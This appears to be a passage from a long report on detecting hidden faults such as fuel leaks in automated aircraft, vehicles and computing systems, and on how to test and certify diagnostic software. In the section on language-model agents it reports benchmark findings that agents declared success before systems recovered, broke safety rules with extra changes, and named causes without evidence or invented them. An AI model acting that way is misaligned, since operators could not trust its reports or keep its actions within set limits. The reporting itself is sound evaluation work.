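One crack can cause both signs, cooler oil and a fuel sum that doesn't balance, only if it is between the heat exchanger and the flow meter, as it was on Flight 236. A leak nearer the tank would leave the oil at its normal temperature. A leak beyond the meter would cool the oil, but the fuel sum would balance and that engine's measured fuel flow would be high.

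A leak and a faulty gauge explain the residual equally well only in a single check. A steady leak that has lost 1.5 tons in three hours will have lost 2 tons after four, while a gauge with a constant error will still be wrong by 1.5 tons. A system that keeps a history can use this difference to distinguish the two, although a gauge whose error grows steadily would look like a leak.

A fault does not always have to be likely to justify acting on it. If the odds of a leak are 1 to 10, diverting is worthwhile when continuing with a leak would be more than 11 times as bad as diverting without one, which is surely the case over an ocean.

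### Learning what normal looks like

Many machines can't be described by a model as simple as the fuel sum. Learned anomaly detection uses records of healthy operation instead. A common program, the autoencoder, learns to compress and then reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly, and the error acts as a residual. Designers usually need examples of each fault to identify which one has occurred. However, faults are rare in many applications (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024, *The LiU-ICE Benchmark*).

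Systems that infer hidden faults can do well but tend to get worse in new conditions. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that won a 2025 competition to diagnose faults in the air path of a car-type engine. The program's autoencoder caused many false alarms on data it had not seen before. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports a similar problem with a space launcher. The false-alarm rate was 3% in one test set and 6% in another, and raising the alarm threshold made the system miss more real faults.

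*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing sensor faults at engine speeds that its designers had kept out of the training data. The system raised an alarm for 80.0% of 31,500 groups of readings with an artificial fault, and offered a diagnosis for 77.3%. Of those diagnoses, 92.1% were correct, so it correctly diagnosed about 71% of the faulty groups. It also raised an alarm for 6.8% of healthy groups.

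Accuracy varied widely between faults. When the system offered a diagnosis, it was right almost every time for noisy sensors and 96% of the time for sensors with a constant offset. It was right only 63% of the time for sensors that multiplied the true value by a wrong factor, and 65% of the time for sensors that could not read above a certain limit. The last fault is presumably hard to recognise because the reading is correct whenever the true value is below that limit.

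This test used new engine speeds but no new types of fault. A system should be able to label a new type of fault "unknown". *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) measures how often a system mistakes an unknown fault for a known condition, and how often it labels a known condition as unknown. With no operators to check, the second error can cause a needless shutdown.

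### Language-model agents

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can work as agents that investigate a fault in steps. The agent reads an alert, looks through logs and measurements, suggests causes and runs checks to choose between them. It may then try to repair the fault. In the fuel example, it could read the level in each tank every ten minutes, compare the engines' fuel flows and look up the oil temperature.

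The best agents of late 2026 can find many hidden faults, often within minutes, but not reliably enough to work without backup. They are weaker at deciding what to do about a fault and confirming that the repair worked.

*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) came closest to testing a physical hidden fault. In its simulation, some of an underwater vehicle's mass shifts forward, as happened on a real vehicle when its battery moved. No sensor measures the shift, which pushes the nose down. The elevator, a control surface at the tail, tilts to compensate. If the shift is large, the elevator reaches its 30-degree limit and the vehicle sinks below its intended depth.

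OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received the vehicle's recent readings and a description of the physics, but was told only the fault's symptom, not its cause. It listed the shifted mass among its three most likely causes in 85% to 90% of trials and ranked it first in 43% to 75%, depending on how much engineering guidance it had. Reactor crews explained about 71% of their difficult faults, but the tasks are too different for a meaningful comparison.

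The model also had to decide whether the vehicle should continue its mission or abort:

| Mass shift | Phase | Correct decision | GPT-5.5 chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Level cruise | Continue | 93% |
| 5 mm | Descent | Continue | 90% |
| 50 mm | Level cruise | Abort | 100% |
| 50 mm | Descent | Abort | 33% |

The last result is alarming because the model usually carried on with a vehicle that could no longer hold its depth. During a descent the vehicle is supposed to point down and get deeper, so the fault partly looks like normal behaviour.

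A vehicle under ice cannot contact a large model in a data centre, so Halba and colleagues also tested three smaller ones that might run on board. The best of them ranked the right cause in its top three in 60% to 78% of trials. Weaker ones often identified the elevator as the cause, although the readings showed it moving exactly as commanded. One small model aborted every mission, which was the right choice only for the large shifts, and it rarely ranked the true cause first.

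Aircraft tests so far concentrate on emergency procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models at the controls of two simulated light aircraft, without a checklist, in emergencies such as restarting an engine in flight. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 72.6% of runs fully correct and 97.3% free of safety violations, but it completed only 53.4% of the tasks correctly in all three attempts. In most failed runs across the 12 models, the model achieved the essential result but left another step undone, which is a different weakness from failing to diagnose a fault.

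According to a summary in *PHOENIX* (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) found that models for spacecraft handled one signal reasonably well but failed when they had to interpret several together. This weakness bears directly on hidden faults, though the study dates from January and newer models may do better. Designers can also leave the numerical work to ordinary software. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a system that calculates residuals from a simulation and uses a trained classifier to suggest likely faults. A language model then compares the evidence with known chains of cause and effect.

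Computing systems provide the most evidence, because researchers can break them repeatedly at little cost. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to repair each of 20 faulty installations of business software while simulated users kept using it. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of runs. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did best in the cockpit test, succeeded in 37%. Results for older models therefore probably understate what current ones can do.

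The main difficulty often came after finding the fault. Agents typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of runs they made every necessary change, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the runs that failed despite these changes, the agent declared success before the system had recovered. In most of the rest, it broke a safety rule, often by making a further change after the correct one.

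Agents do worse when faults overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The agents had to work out which alerts belonged together. The best scored 41.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal credit for noticing, locating and repairing a fault. The agents often noticed and located faults but almost never finished a repair while the fault was active. The schedule was deliberately harsh, with each fault lasting only 4 to 12 minutes.

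Agents sometimes name the right cause of a fault without having established it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. The best accuracy was 78% on one system and 68% on another. But in about three cases out of ten, GPT-5 gave the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that another test, OpenRCA 2.0, found the same problem in a large share of correct answers. A lucky guess is as useful as a diagnosis for fixing the current fault, but it is poor evidence that the agent will find the next one.

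Human experts can still far outperform automated systems. In a July 2026 test that Fu and colleagues cite, database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

### Faults outside the model and cues no sensor carries

A residual can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, if the fault disturbs the balance. Identifying the fault is harder. The Bayesian calculation divides all of the probability between a leak and a gauge fault, so any other cause gets none. For example, if someone had entered 40 tons at departure when the tanks held 38.5, the calculation would favour a gauge fault by ten to one, even though the gauge was correct. A designer can add an "unknown" explanation, but has to guess how common unknown faults are and what readings they would produce.

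Language models can suggest causes that no designer listed, but *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models made up plausible causes when an incident report contained little evidence. In one case, users could not upload files because someone had changed the settings of a system that distributes traffic between servers. The model identified the upload problem but blamed a vague fault in the "backend service, API, or database".

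When two faults produce identical readings, no method can use those readings alone to tell them apart. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether language models recognise this, using pairs of cases with the same visible data but different causes. The right answer is that either cause is possible. A system that recognises this can collect more evidence or choose an action that is safe in both cases.

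A person on board may have evidence that the machine lacks. According to a procedure for the Gulfstream G450 business jet, quoted in Code7700's *Fuel Leak*, a smell of fuel in the cabin can identify a leak. The procedure also mentions a change in the trim needed to keep the wings level, which an autopilot could measure as easily as a pilot could feel it. But an automated system could not detect the smell without a vapour sensor in the cabin. In the worked example, the smell might help as much as the cold oil to distinguish a leak from a gauge fault.

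The crew's ability to feel vibration is easier to replace, because vibration sensors are common and can detect changes too slight for a person to feel. A designer who removes the crew should list the smells, sounds and sensations they relied on, then add sensors for those that would change a diagnosis.

### False alarms with no crew to filter them

A crew can look at an odd alarm, check other instruments and decide to carry on. The Gulfstream procedure warns pilots not to start the leak procedure if erratic fuel gauges are the only sign of a leak. An automated replacement has to make this judgement itself, and a false alarm may lead straight to a diversion or a shutdown.

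The fuel example shows the trade-off. Suppose an airline makes 1,000 flights a day, with one fuel check on each and a diversion whenever the residual passes a threshold:

| Threshold | Needless diversions | Time to detect a leak of 0.5 tons an hour | Time to detect a leak of 13 tons an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 tons (3 standard deviations) | More than one a day | 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
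| 1.44 tons (4 standard deviations) | About one a month | 2 hours 53 minutes | Under 7 minutes |

The times assume continuous monitoring, which would produce more false alarms than a single check. Even so, the higher threshold is clearly better here, because it prevents most needless diversions and detects a fast leak less than two minutes later.

Also requiring cold oil before diverting would reduce needless diversions at the lower threshold to about one every two years, if healthy engines show an odd oil temperature one time in 1,000. But the system would then miss half of all leaks. It would be better to match the response to the evidence. At 1.08 tons, the system could keep the crossfeed valve shut and repeat the measurement, which has almost no downside. It could then divert if the residual kept growing or the oil turned cold.

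For most machines the false-alarm rate is much higher than in this example. The diesel system has a rate of 6.8%, so if it checked a healthy truck once an hour, it would raise a false alarm about every 15 hours of driving. A mechanic could deal with these alarms at the depot, but an unattended truck that stopped for each one would be useless.

For now, operators of expensive equipment mostly keep a person supervising automated systems. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that help run instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray laboratory near Chicago. Operators can override an agent immediately. The control software enforces the physical limits, so safety does not depend on the agent's judgement.

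Human filtering can fail too. In another A320 incident that Airbus describes, the gauge showed a ton more fuel than the aircraft had. When the low-level alert went off, the crew checked the fuel display, saw nothing wrong and decided the alert was false. One engine stopped during the approach, and they landed safely on the other. The alert came from sensors independent of the gauge, so software that gave it priority over the display would have done better than the crew.

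## Whether a test can show that diagnostic reasoning is covered

Software that contained the A330's entire handbook could pass a test of every page. If testers set off the fuel-imbalance advisory, it would open the crossfeed valve, and if they told it that fuel was leaking, it would carry out the leak procedure. On Flight 236 it would still have made the pilots' mistake of opening the crossfeed valve, because nobody would have told it about the leak.

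Tests like these measure *procedure coverage*, the share of listed procedures that a system carries out correctly when their triggers occur. *Fault coverage*, the share of faults arising in service that the system handles adequately, is much harder to measure. It includes hidden faults, which trigger no listed procedure, and a system with complete procedure coverage can still be unable to find any of them.

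### Why a short examination is enough for a pilot

Human pilots also take short tests that consist largely of procedures. Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, tells examiners testing pilots in multi-crew aeroplanes to choose at least three of nine abnormal and emergency procedures (*Application Report Form Rev 1 Multi Crew Operations Aeroplane Skill Test Endorsement*, 2022). A candidate can therefore pass without demonstrating the other six.

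The US Navy puts more weight on judgement. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a University of Maryland thesis by a naval officer, describes how a pilot qualifies to command a helicopter. The candidate needs at least 500 flight hours and then faces an oral board, typically lasting two hours. A junior officer asks for facts from memory, such as an oil-pressure limit. More senior officers describe difficult situations and ask what the candidate would do. One commanding officer liked to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question with no right answer. After the board, the commanding officer decides whether to trust the candidate's judgement when things go wrong.

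Costello contrasts this "trust process" with the engineering evidence the Navy demands for aircraft. In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) similarly distinguish rules that make an aircraft "safe to fly" from rules that ensure it is "flown safely". When software replaces the pilot, the pilot's judgement becomes part of the aircraft, and an authority would normally want engineering evidence for it.

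A two-hour board is enough for a person because the examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who can explain how to handle an engine fire can almost certainly also recognise smoke, understand that a tank with a hole in it will empty, and tell when two gauges cannot both be right. The board never tests these abilities because they nearly always come with the ones it does test.

A machine may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in a human. In the underwater-vehicle simulation, GPT-5.5 always handled the large shift of mass correctly in level cruise but usually got it wrong during a descent. An examiner who had tested only level cruise would have wrongly concluded that it could handle the shift reliably in both.

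Human examinations do not prove much about whether a person can diagnose hidden faults either. The European research project Man4Gen found that pilots sometimes have difficulty responding quickly to unexpected and challenging situations, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. The reactor crews who missed simulated leaks all held licences. Authorities can accept such weak evidence about one pilot because a second pilot is usually there and because they have decades of accident records for licensed pilots in general, whereas a new machine has no such record.

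Machines have two advantages over people in testing: they can take thousands of tests, and one result applies to every identical copy. But the result may not hold after the software changes. Alves and colleagues say that revalidating a whole vehicle each time it learns something small is not feasible with current methods.

### A helicopter that passed its landing tests

In the thesis, Costello also applied ordinary test methods to a system meant to replace a pilot's judgement. Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft company, had fitted a UH-1 helicopter with software that chose a landing spot using a laser scanner and then landed the helicopter there. A safety pilot sat at the controls. Costello analysed the flight data as the Navy would have if the company had applied for a clearance.

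The first six flights, in December 2017 and January 2018, took place under controlled conditions. The testers put plastic cases in the landing area as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the area during some approaches. The software landed 33 times and needed 25 landings to pass. The safety pilot did not have to abort any landing for breaking the rules.

But on two of those flights the safety pilot had to take over soon after take-off because the helicopter was heading for trees, and the second time it would have hit them. The laser had detected the trees, but the software took several seconds to add them to its map and plan a way round. No alarm reported that the map was out of date, so this was a hidden fault in the automation itself. The safety pilot found it by looking out of the window. Both flights still have a perfect record in Costello's table of results because the table covers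 only landings.

The next 15 flights took place during a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert. The software made 46 landings, at least one of them in dust so thick that the crew could not see the ground. It also rejected sites because of shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored. At one site, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, but the software treated them as obstacles and went elsewhere. Costello showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders. They all agreed that the system was not fit to make a pilot's decisions, and Costello concluded that the Navy would not have cleared it.

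The desert results are a problem for delivery more than for safety, since Costello found that none of the system's poor choices there would have been unsafe. An owner could deal with this problem by sending the system only to cleared landing sites. The fault involving the trees is more worrying because it appeared outside the task the testers were scoring.

### Designing a test for hidden faults

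No accepted standard exists for testing autonomous systems, as Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, point out. Their guidance, from the University of York, asks developers to justify the choice of tests in writing. The developer has to explain why the tests cover enough of the safety requirements, the operating conditions and their combinations, and the rare events that could do serious harm. For hidden faults, a test could follow six steps:

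1. Choose classes of fault, such as leaks or stuck valves, from failure analyses and incident records.
2. Have a separate team create *held-out faults* in each class. These are faults that the team keeps from the designers and from any training data, and uses only in testing.
3. Add combinations of faults, and sensors that give believable but wrong readings.
4. Mix in healthy runs, some with harmless oddities such as a flickering gauge.
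5. Give qualified operators the same cases with the same readings, and do not tell them which runs contain a fault.
6. Score detection, cause, time, action and false alarms separately.

A held-out fault can be used only once. If the system fails and the designers study the fault, they may fix only that case, so the separate team has to choose a new one. Aurora's engineers dealt with the trees by adding a delay at take-off so the software could finish its map. The problem did not come back, but a fair retest would use a different kind of late information, such as an obstacle that appears during a turn in mid-flight.

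Apart from the fault being tested, a held-out case should be familiar. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes what can go wrong otherwise in software that classifies epileptic seizures from brain recordings. The researchers remove one type of seizure from the training data and check whether the software recognises it as new. If the recording also comes from a new patient, the software may be reacting to the patient instead of the seizure, so they report results for new and familiar patients separately. Similarly, an aviation tester who took every held-out fault from an unfamiliar aircraft could not tell whether the system was reacting to the fault or to the aircraft.

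Combined faults are good cases to keep out of training and use in the test, because designers can easily train on each fault separately and forget the combination. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), software learns to recognise healthy bearings, damage to the inner ring and damage to the outer ring. Combined damage appears only in the test, where the correct answer is "unknown". This answer doesn't identify the damage, but it may be enough reason to anchor a ship.

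Testers can also use *adaptive testing*, which Alves and colleagues describe. Software tries different combinations and timings of faults in a simulator and concentrates on those that bring the system closest to failure. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often the system will fail in service, because the program selects the worst cases.

Alves and colleagues want an automated pilot to be "checked out" like a human one, including on problems that the manual does not solve. They would compare its results with those of human pilots in the simulator, and they consider a simple pass or fail usually inappropriate. The crew of Flight 236 illustrate why:

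| Measure | Question | Air Transat crew |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did they notice that something was wrong? | Yes, they saw the low oil about 20 minutes after the crack |
| Cause | Did they identify the leak? | No, they blamed a computer |
| Time | How soon did they do something useful? | After 67 minutes, when they turned towards Lajes |
| Action | Was the response adequate? | Diverting was right, but opening the crossfeed valve was not |
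| False alarms | How often do they act on faults that do not exist? | One flight cannot show this |

A test that counted only survival would have passed them. Du and colleagues, who run software agents at an X-ray laboratory, recommend a separate score for *unsupported attribution*, or naming a cause without evidence for it. They also recommend recording diagnosis separately from recovery, since a system can find a fault and fail to fix it.

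### When operators disagree about the right answer

Testers know the cause of a simulated fault because they introduced the fault themselves. Operators may still disagree about how to respond, and then someone has to decide which actions count as correct.

The same test pilot flew all 15 flights in the desert trials, so the software was judged largely against one person's opinion. On the first flight, it rejected two of four landing zones. The pilot thought a crew could have landed in the rejected zones, but only with a lot of coordination and judgement, so another qualified pilot might well have rejected them too. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* points out more generally that pilots vary widely in ability, which leaves open whose performance a machine should have to match.

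A panel of operators is better than one pilot, and the agreement test for "reasonable" behaviour already requires a panel. But a panel can split, and a majority can be wrong. Testers can also use a simulator to compare the proposed actions without a vote. They can stop the run at the moment of disagreement, continue it once with each action, and repeat this for every fault that fits the readings so far. For Flight 236, such runs would have shown that leaving the crossfeed valve shut was safe with or without a leak, while opening it was safe only if there was no leak.

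Trying every fault that fits the readings also guards against hindsight, because an action gets no credit for happening to suit the one the testers chose. If several actions end safely, the test should accept any of them. If none does, as with the commanding officer's one-way mission, the case can't help decide whether a candidate passes, though it may still show how the candidate thinks.

### What 300 perfect trials prove

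Suppose the system handles 300 simulated faults without a miss. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. A quick approximation for larger samples is to divide three by the number of trials:

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
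|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

The helicopter's 33 landings are in the second row, so they could not rule out a failure on one landing in 12. Many current tests of diagnostic software are no larger. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) presents an agent that diagnoses industrial machines. One of its bearing tests has 100 samples, 33 or 34 for each of three conditions. Another has 180 abnormal samples, and even a perfect score on those would only show that the miss rate is below about 1.7%.

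It is much easier to show that a machine is better than people at something they do badly than to show that it is reliable. In the first row of the table, a machine that solved nine difficult faults in a row would probably be better than the reactor crews, who failed 29% of the time. But 35 attempts are too few to establish the crews' failure rate. It could have been as low as 15%, and the machine would need 19 successes in a row to show that it was better than that.

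These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If testers run one cracked pipe 300 times in different weather, the system will probably pass or fail nearly all of the runs together. If they instead pick 30 kinds of fault at random and run each ten times, a perfect score would show, with 95% confidence, that the system is blind to no more than about 10% of kinds, because the 30 kinds, not the 300 runs, are the independent trials. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents software for detecting when a robot is about to fail, tunes the software on some tasks and reports results on unseen ones separately. This is good practice, but each real-robot test has 40 runs of a single unseen task. The paper repeats the experiment with three random divisions of the tasks, which helps only a little because there are four tasks in all.

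The faults used in the trials also have to resemble those that occur in service, but a realistic sample may include too few hidden faults to show how well the system handles them. Suppose hidden faults make up 1% of all faults, and the system misses half of them but handles everything else. Its overall miss rate is then 0.5%. If the testers draw 300 faults in realistic proportions, only about three will be hidden, and the system has a 22% chance of a perfect score. So hidden faults need a sample of their own. To combine the results from the two samples into an overall miss rate, the testers would have to know how common hidden faults are, and nobody knows this for airliners.

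### Fault types that have not happened yet

Incident records can give a rough idea of how often new types of fault will appear. Suppose an airline has 400 incident reports, and 12 of them each describe a type of fault found in no other report. The chance that the next report describes a new type is then about 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. This is called the *Good-Turing estimate*.

Of the 400 reports, 12 are of a type that appears in none of the other 399. Each of those 12 would have surprised someone who had read all the rest, so the next report should be a surprise about 12 times in 400. With only 12 such cases the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large.

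If 97% of future faults are of known types and the system misses at most 1% of those, they add about 1% to the overall miss rate. If it also misses every fault of a new type, those add another 3%, for a total of about 4%. Further testing on known types could remove at most the first 1%. To get below 3%, a developer would have to show that the system can handle at least some new types of fault, which is the purpose of held-out faults.

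Neither figure covers faults that nobody reported, and a crew that wrongly blames a gauge will file its report under the wrong type. The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide the types. Treating every leaking pipe as its own type produces many more types with a single report than treating all leaks as one type. Both figures are reliable only if the future resembles the past, so a new engine or a software update weakens them. Neither figure measures harm, so the one fault in a hundred that the system misses could be a broken reading light or a fuel leak over an ocean.

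### Running silently beside a crew

Silent running can also test a system on real flights before anyone depends on it. The system receives the same data as the human crew and records what it would have concluded and done, but controls nothing.

This is a very good way to measure false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, an airline needs about 30,000 hours with no false alarms. A hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day would log those hours in a month, with real sensors, weather and wear.

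Silent running measures misses poorly because real hidden faults are rare. If one occurs every 100,000 hours, the same fleet would probably encounter none in that month and would need about 82 years to encounter 300. The simulator therefore supplies the faults, and the silent trial supplies the healthy flights.

When the software reports a fault and the pilots notice nothing, either could be right, and only a mechanic's inspection can settle it. Du and colleagues warn against treating a missing observation as a sign of health. For example, an error log may be empty because the program that collects errors has stopped. For each disagreement, the airline should record whether an inspection found a fault, found none or never took place. If it counts uninspected aircraft as healthy, it will mark correct warnings as false alarms.

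A silent trial also cannot show how the software's own actions would have turned out. Once the Air Transat pilots had opened the crossfeed valve, every later reading reflected their decision. If software running silently on that flight would have left the valve shut, its outputs for the rest of the flight would have been responses to a situation it would not have created.

### A monitor for the whole aircraft

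Testing before approval can be combined with checking in service. The independent monitor that Alves and colleagues propose compares the state of the whole aircraft, including the actions of any human pilot, with a simple model of safe flight. They estimate the remaining risk per hour as no more than

C₁ × F × M + C₂ × A

F is the chance per hour that the aircraft gets into a potentially unsafe condition, and M is the chance that the monitor misses it. A is the chance per hour of a false alarm. C₁ is the cost of a missed danger, and C₂ is the cost of a false alarm.

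Because a missed danger could destroy the aircraft, Alves and colleagues want F × M to be about one in a billion per hour. They suggest that M should be at most 0.1, a number they admit to "plucking" from the air. The rest of the aircraft would then have to keep F to about one in 100 million per hour. The monitor therefore makes the developer's target ten times easier, but confirming it by testing alone would still take some 300 million hours without a failure, which is impractical.

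The case for M rests on simplicity. According to Alves and colleagues, it is enough to be 90% confident that the monitor has no flaws, and a short list of rules is much easier to check than a computer pilot. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such rules always hold. Costello's thesis, for example, lists all 256 possible results of eight yes-or-no checks in a landing protocol, which permits a landing only if the site passes every check. Hawkins and colleagues explain that such a proof covers every state of the model, so no one has to ask whether there were enough tests. But someone still has to show that the model matches the real machine and its surroundings. Even a perfect landing protocol would not have helped a helicopter whose map was several seconds old. Hawkins and colleagues advise using such proofs with caution and together with testing.

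Multiplying F × M is valid only if the monitor and the automation fail independently, and that assumption is most doubtful for hidden faults. Alves and colleagues require the monitor to have a different design and to be physically separate. But they also assume it uses the aircraft's ordinary data, so one faulty fuel gauge could mislead both the monitor and the automation. A monitor for hidden faults needs at least a few sensors of its own, like the low-level sensors in the A320's tanks.

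Alves and colleagues would allow roughly one false alarm per aircraft per year, or about three a day in a fleet of 1,000. They are considering an aircraft with one pilot, who can override a false alarm. If nobody is on board, each false alarm could cause a diversion.

### Approval in stages

Authorities can approve an automated system in stages. Du and colleagues recommend that agents at their laboratory begin with read-only diagnosis, then propose changes for people to review, and only later carry out selected procedures themselves. Vertical describes a similar approach for aircraft, with an authority certifying one function at a time. For example, a computer might take off and land, while the pilot chooses heading, speed and altitude in between. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* reports on a two-day meeting where officials, companies and academics agreed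 on a strategy for certifying naval aircraft in this way, using air-to-air refuelling by an uncrewed aircraft as their example.

Costello proposes approving a system based on what it will not do. The software could choose its own landing spot, but never one that was too steep or too close to an obstacle. This approach suits a task with known limits, and it can extend to some hidden faults. For example, an authority could require that an aircraft never continue across an ocean with more than 3.5 tons of fuel unaccounted for. Such rules protect only against dangers that someone thought to forbid.

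The weakness of staged approval is that people still help the system at every stage except the last. If a supervisor steps in whenever something looks odd, the system may build up an excellent record that is partly due to the supervisor. The helicopter's flights past the trees ended safely because someone stepped in. An authority should therefore count every human intervention as a failure of the system unless a replay in the simulator shows that the system would have coped.

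After full approval, incident reports replace supervisors as the main source of new information. Each new type of fault can be added to the simulator for later versions, and the Good-Turing estimate can be updated from the number of types reported only once. But Eriksen's records of near-misses on ships suggest that removing the crew also removes most of the people who report incidents. The owner of an uncrewed fleet would have to make up for this with thorough inspections, and count it as a miss whenever a mechanic finds a worn or broken part that the software had not flagged.

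### Faults that nobody imagined

The most serious objection to this testing is that a simulator contains only the faults that somebody put into it. The helicopter's slow map supports the objection, because engineers learned about it from real flights, and probably nobody would have thought to simulate a delay between the laser detecting trees and the map including them.

Using held-out faults partly addresses the objection. Someone still has to imagine these faults, but if the testers do so instead of the designers, the test can show whether the system handles faults its designers did not expect. The test is more useful the more differently the two teams think. Engineers from the same company who have read the same accident reports will probably overlook many of the same things.

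Testers can also simulate the machinery in enough physical detail that symptoms follow from the damage. They would crack a simulated pipe at a random point, and the model would calculate the pressures, flows and temperatures, so nobody would have to write the gauge readings in advance. This can produce combinations of symptoms that nobody foresaw, but only through connections that the model includes. A simulator that treated fuel and oil as separate systems would have shown normal oil readings during a fuel leak. Software that had passed every test in that simulator might have taken the cold oil on Flight 236 as evidence against a leak.

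Damaging real equipment on the ground avoids that problem, because a real heat exchanger cools the oil even if no engineer thought to model it. Such tests are slow and expensive, so testers could use them mainly to check the simulator. If a dozen real leaks produce readings that the simulator did not predict, its other results deserve much less confidence.

If critics demand that a machine be tested on every possible fault, defenders of automation can fairly reply that pilots train in simulators with the same gaps. But people who have never practised handling a leak can still do the fuel sum that saved the Virgin crew of 1997, because they know that fuel does not vanish. A developer who wants the same benefit of the doubt for a machine would have to show that it can also apply such general knowledge to faults it has never encountered.
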